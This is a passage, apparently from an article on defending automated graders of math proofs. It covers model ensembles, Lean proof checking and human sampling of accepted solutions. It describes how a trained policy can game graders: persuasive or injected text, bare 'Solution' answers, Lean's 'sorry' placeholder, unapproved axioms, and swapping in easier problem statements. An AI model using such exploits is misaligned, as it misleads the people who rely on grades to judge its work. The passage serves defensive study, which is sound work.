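Each added member takes more compute, and requiring unanimity lowers recall, as it did for Grayzel's three models. An ensemble is still vulnerable to any text that fools every member.

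### Formal proof checking

Proof assistants such as Lean offer the strongest protection against persuasive text. The writer states the problem and the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks every inference. The program ignores comments, so flattery and injected instructions have no effect, and it rejects a submission that contains only the word "Solution".

The weak point is the formal statement of the problem. Lean can confirm that 240/15 = 16, but not that dividing 240 by 15 answers the question about the tank. Small details of the translation can also change the meaning. Division of natural numbers in Lean discards the remainder, so if the tank held 250 litres, Lean would accept 250/15 = 16, although the tank would take 16 minutes and 40 seconds to empty. If a language model translates the student's solution, that model also becomes a target for misleading text.

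A grader that uses Lean also needs careful settings, because Lean lets a writer leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry" and gives a warning instead of an error. The grader must reject proofs that contain this placeholder or introduce unapproved axioms, and it should supply the problem statement itself so that the solver can't substitute an easier one. Few students write in Lean, and translating ordinary proofs into it takes expertise, so the method is better suited to training AI provers than to grading schoolwork.

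### People reading a sample

People can notice an attack that nobody had thought to test for, but they should sample from the accepted solutions, because that is where the false positives are. If 5% of accepted solutions are wrong, reading 59 at random gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong solution. If 1% are wrong, the same chance requires reading 299.

Reading a random sample of solutions works best once the policy often exploits a weakness in the grader. During training, a program can detect many exploits sooner by counting duplicate responses, because a policy that writes "Solution" for every problem produces thousands of them. Reviewers can also prioritize very short solutions and those on which two graders disagree, but they should keep part of the sample random in case the policy finds an exploit that looks like a normal solution.

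This defence can still miss rare errors and mistakes that people also miss. People can see at a glance that a colon is not an answer, but even experts often disagree about the logic of research-level proofs, as the repeated grading for *IMProofBench* showed. Reading 299 such proofs could also take weeks.
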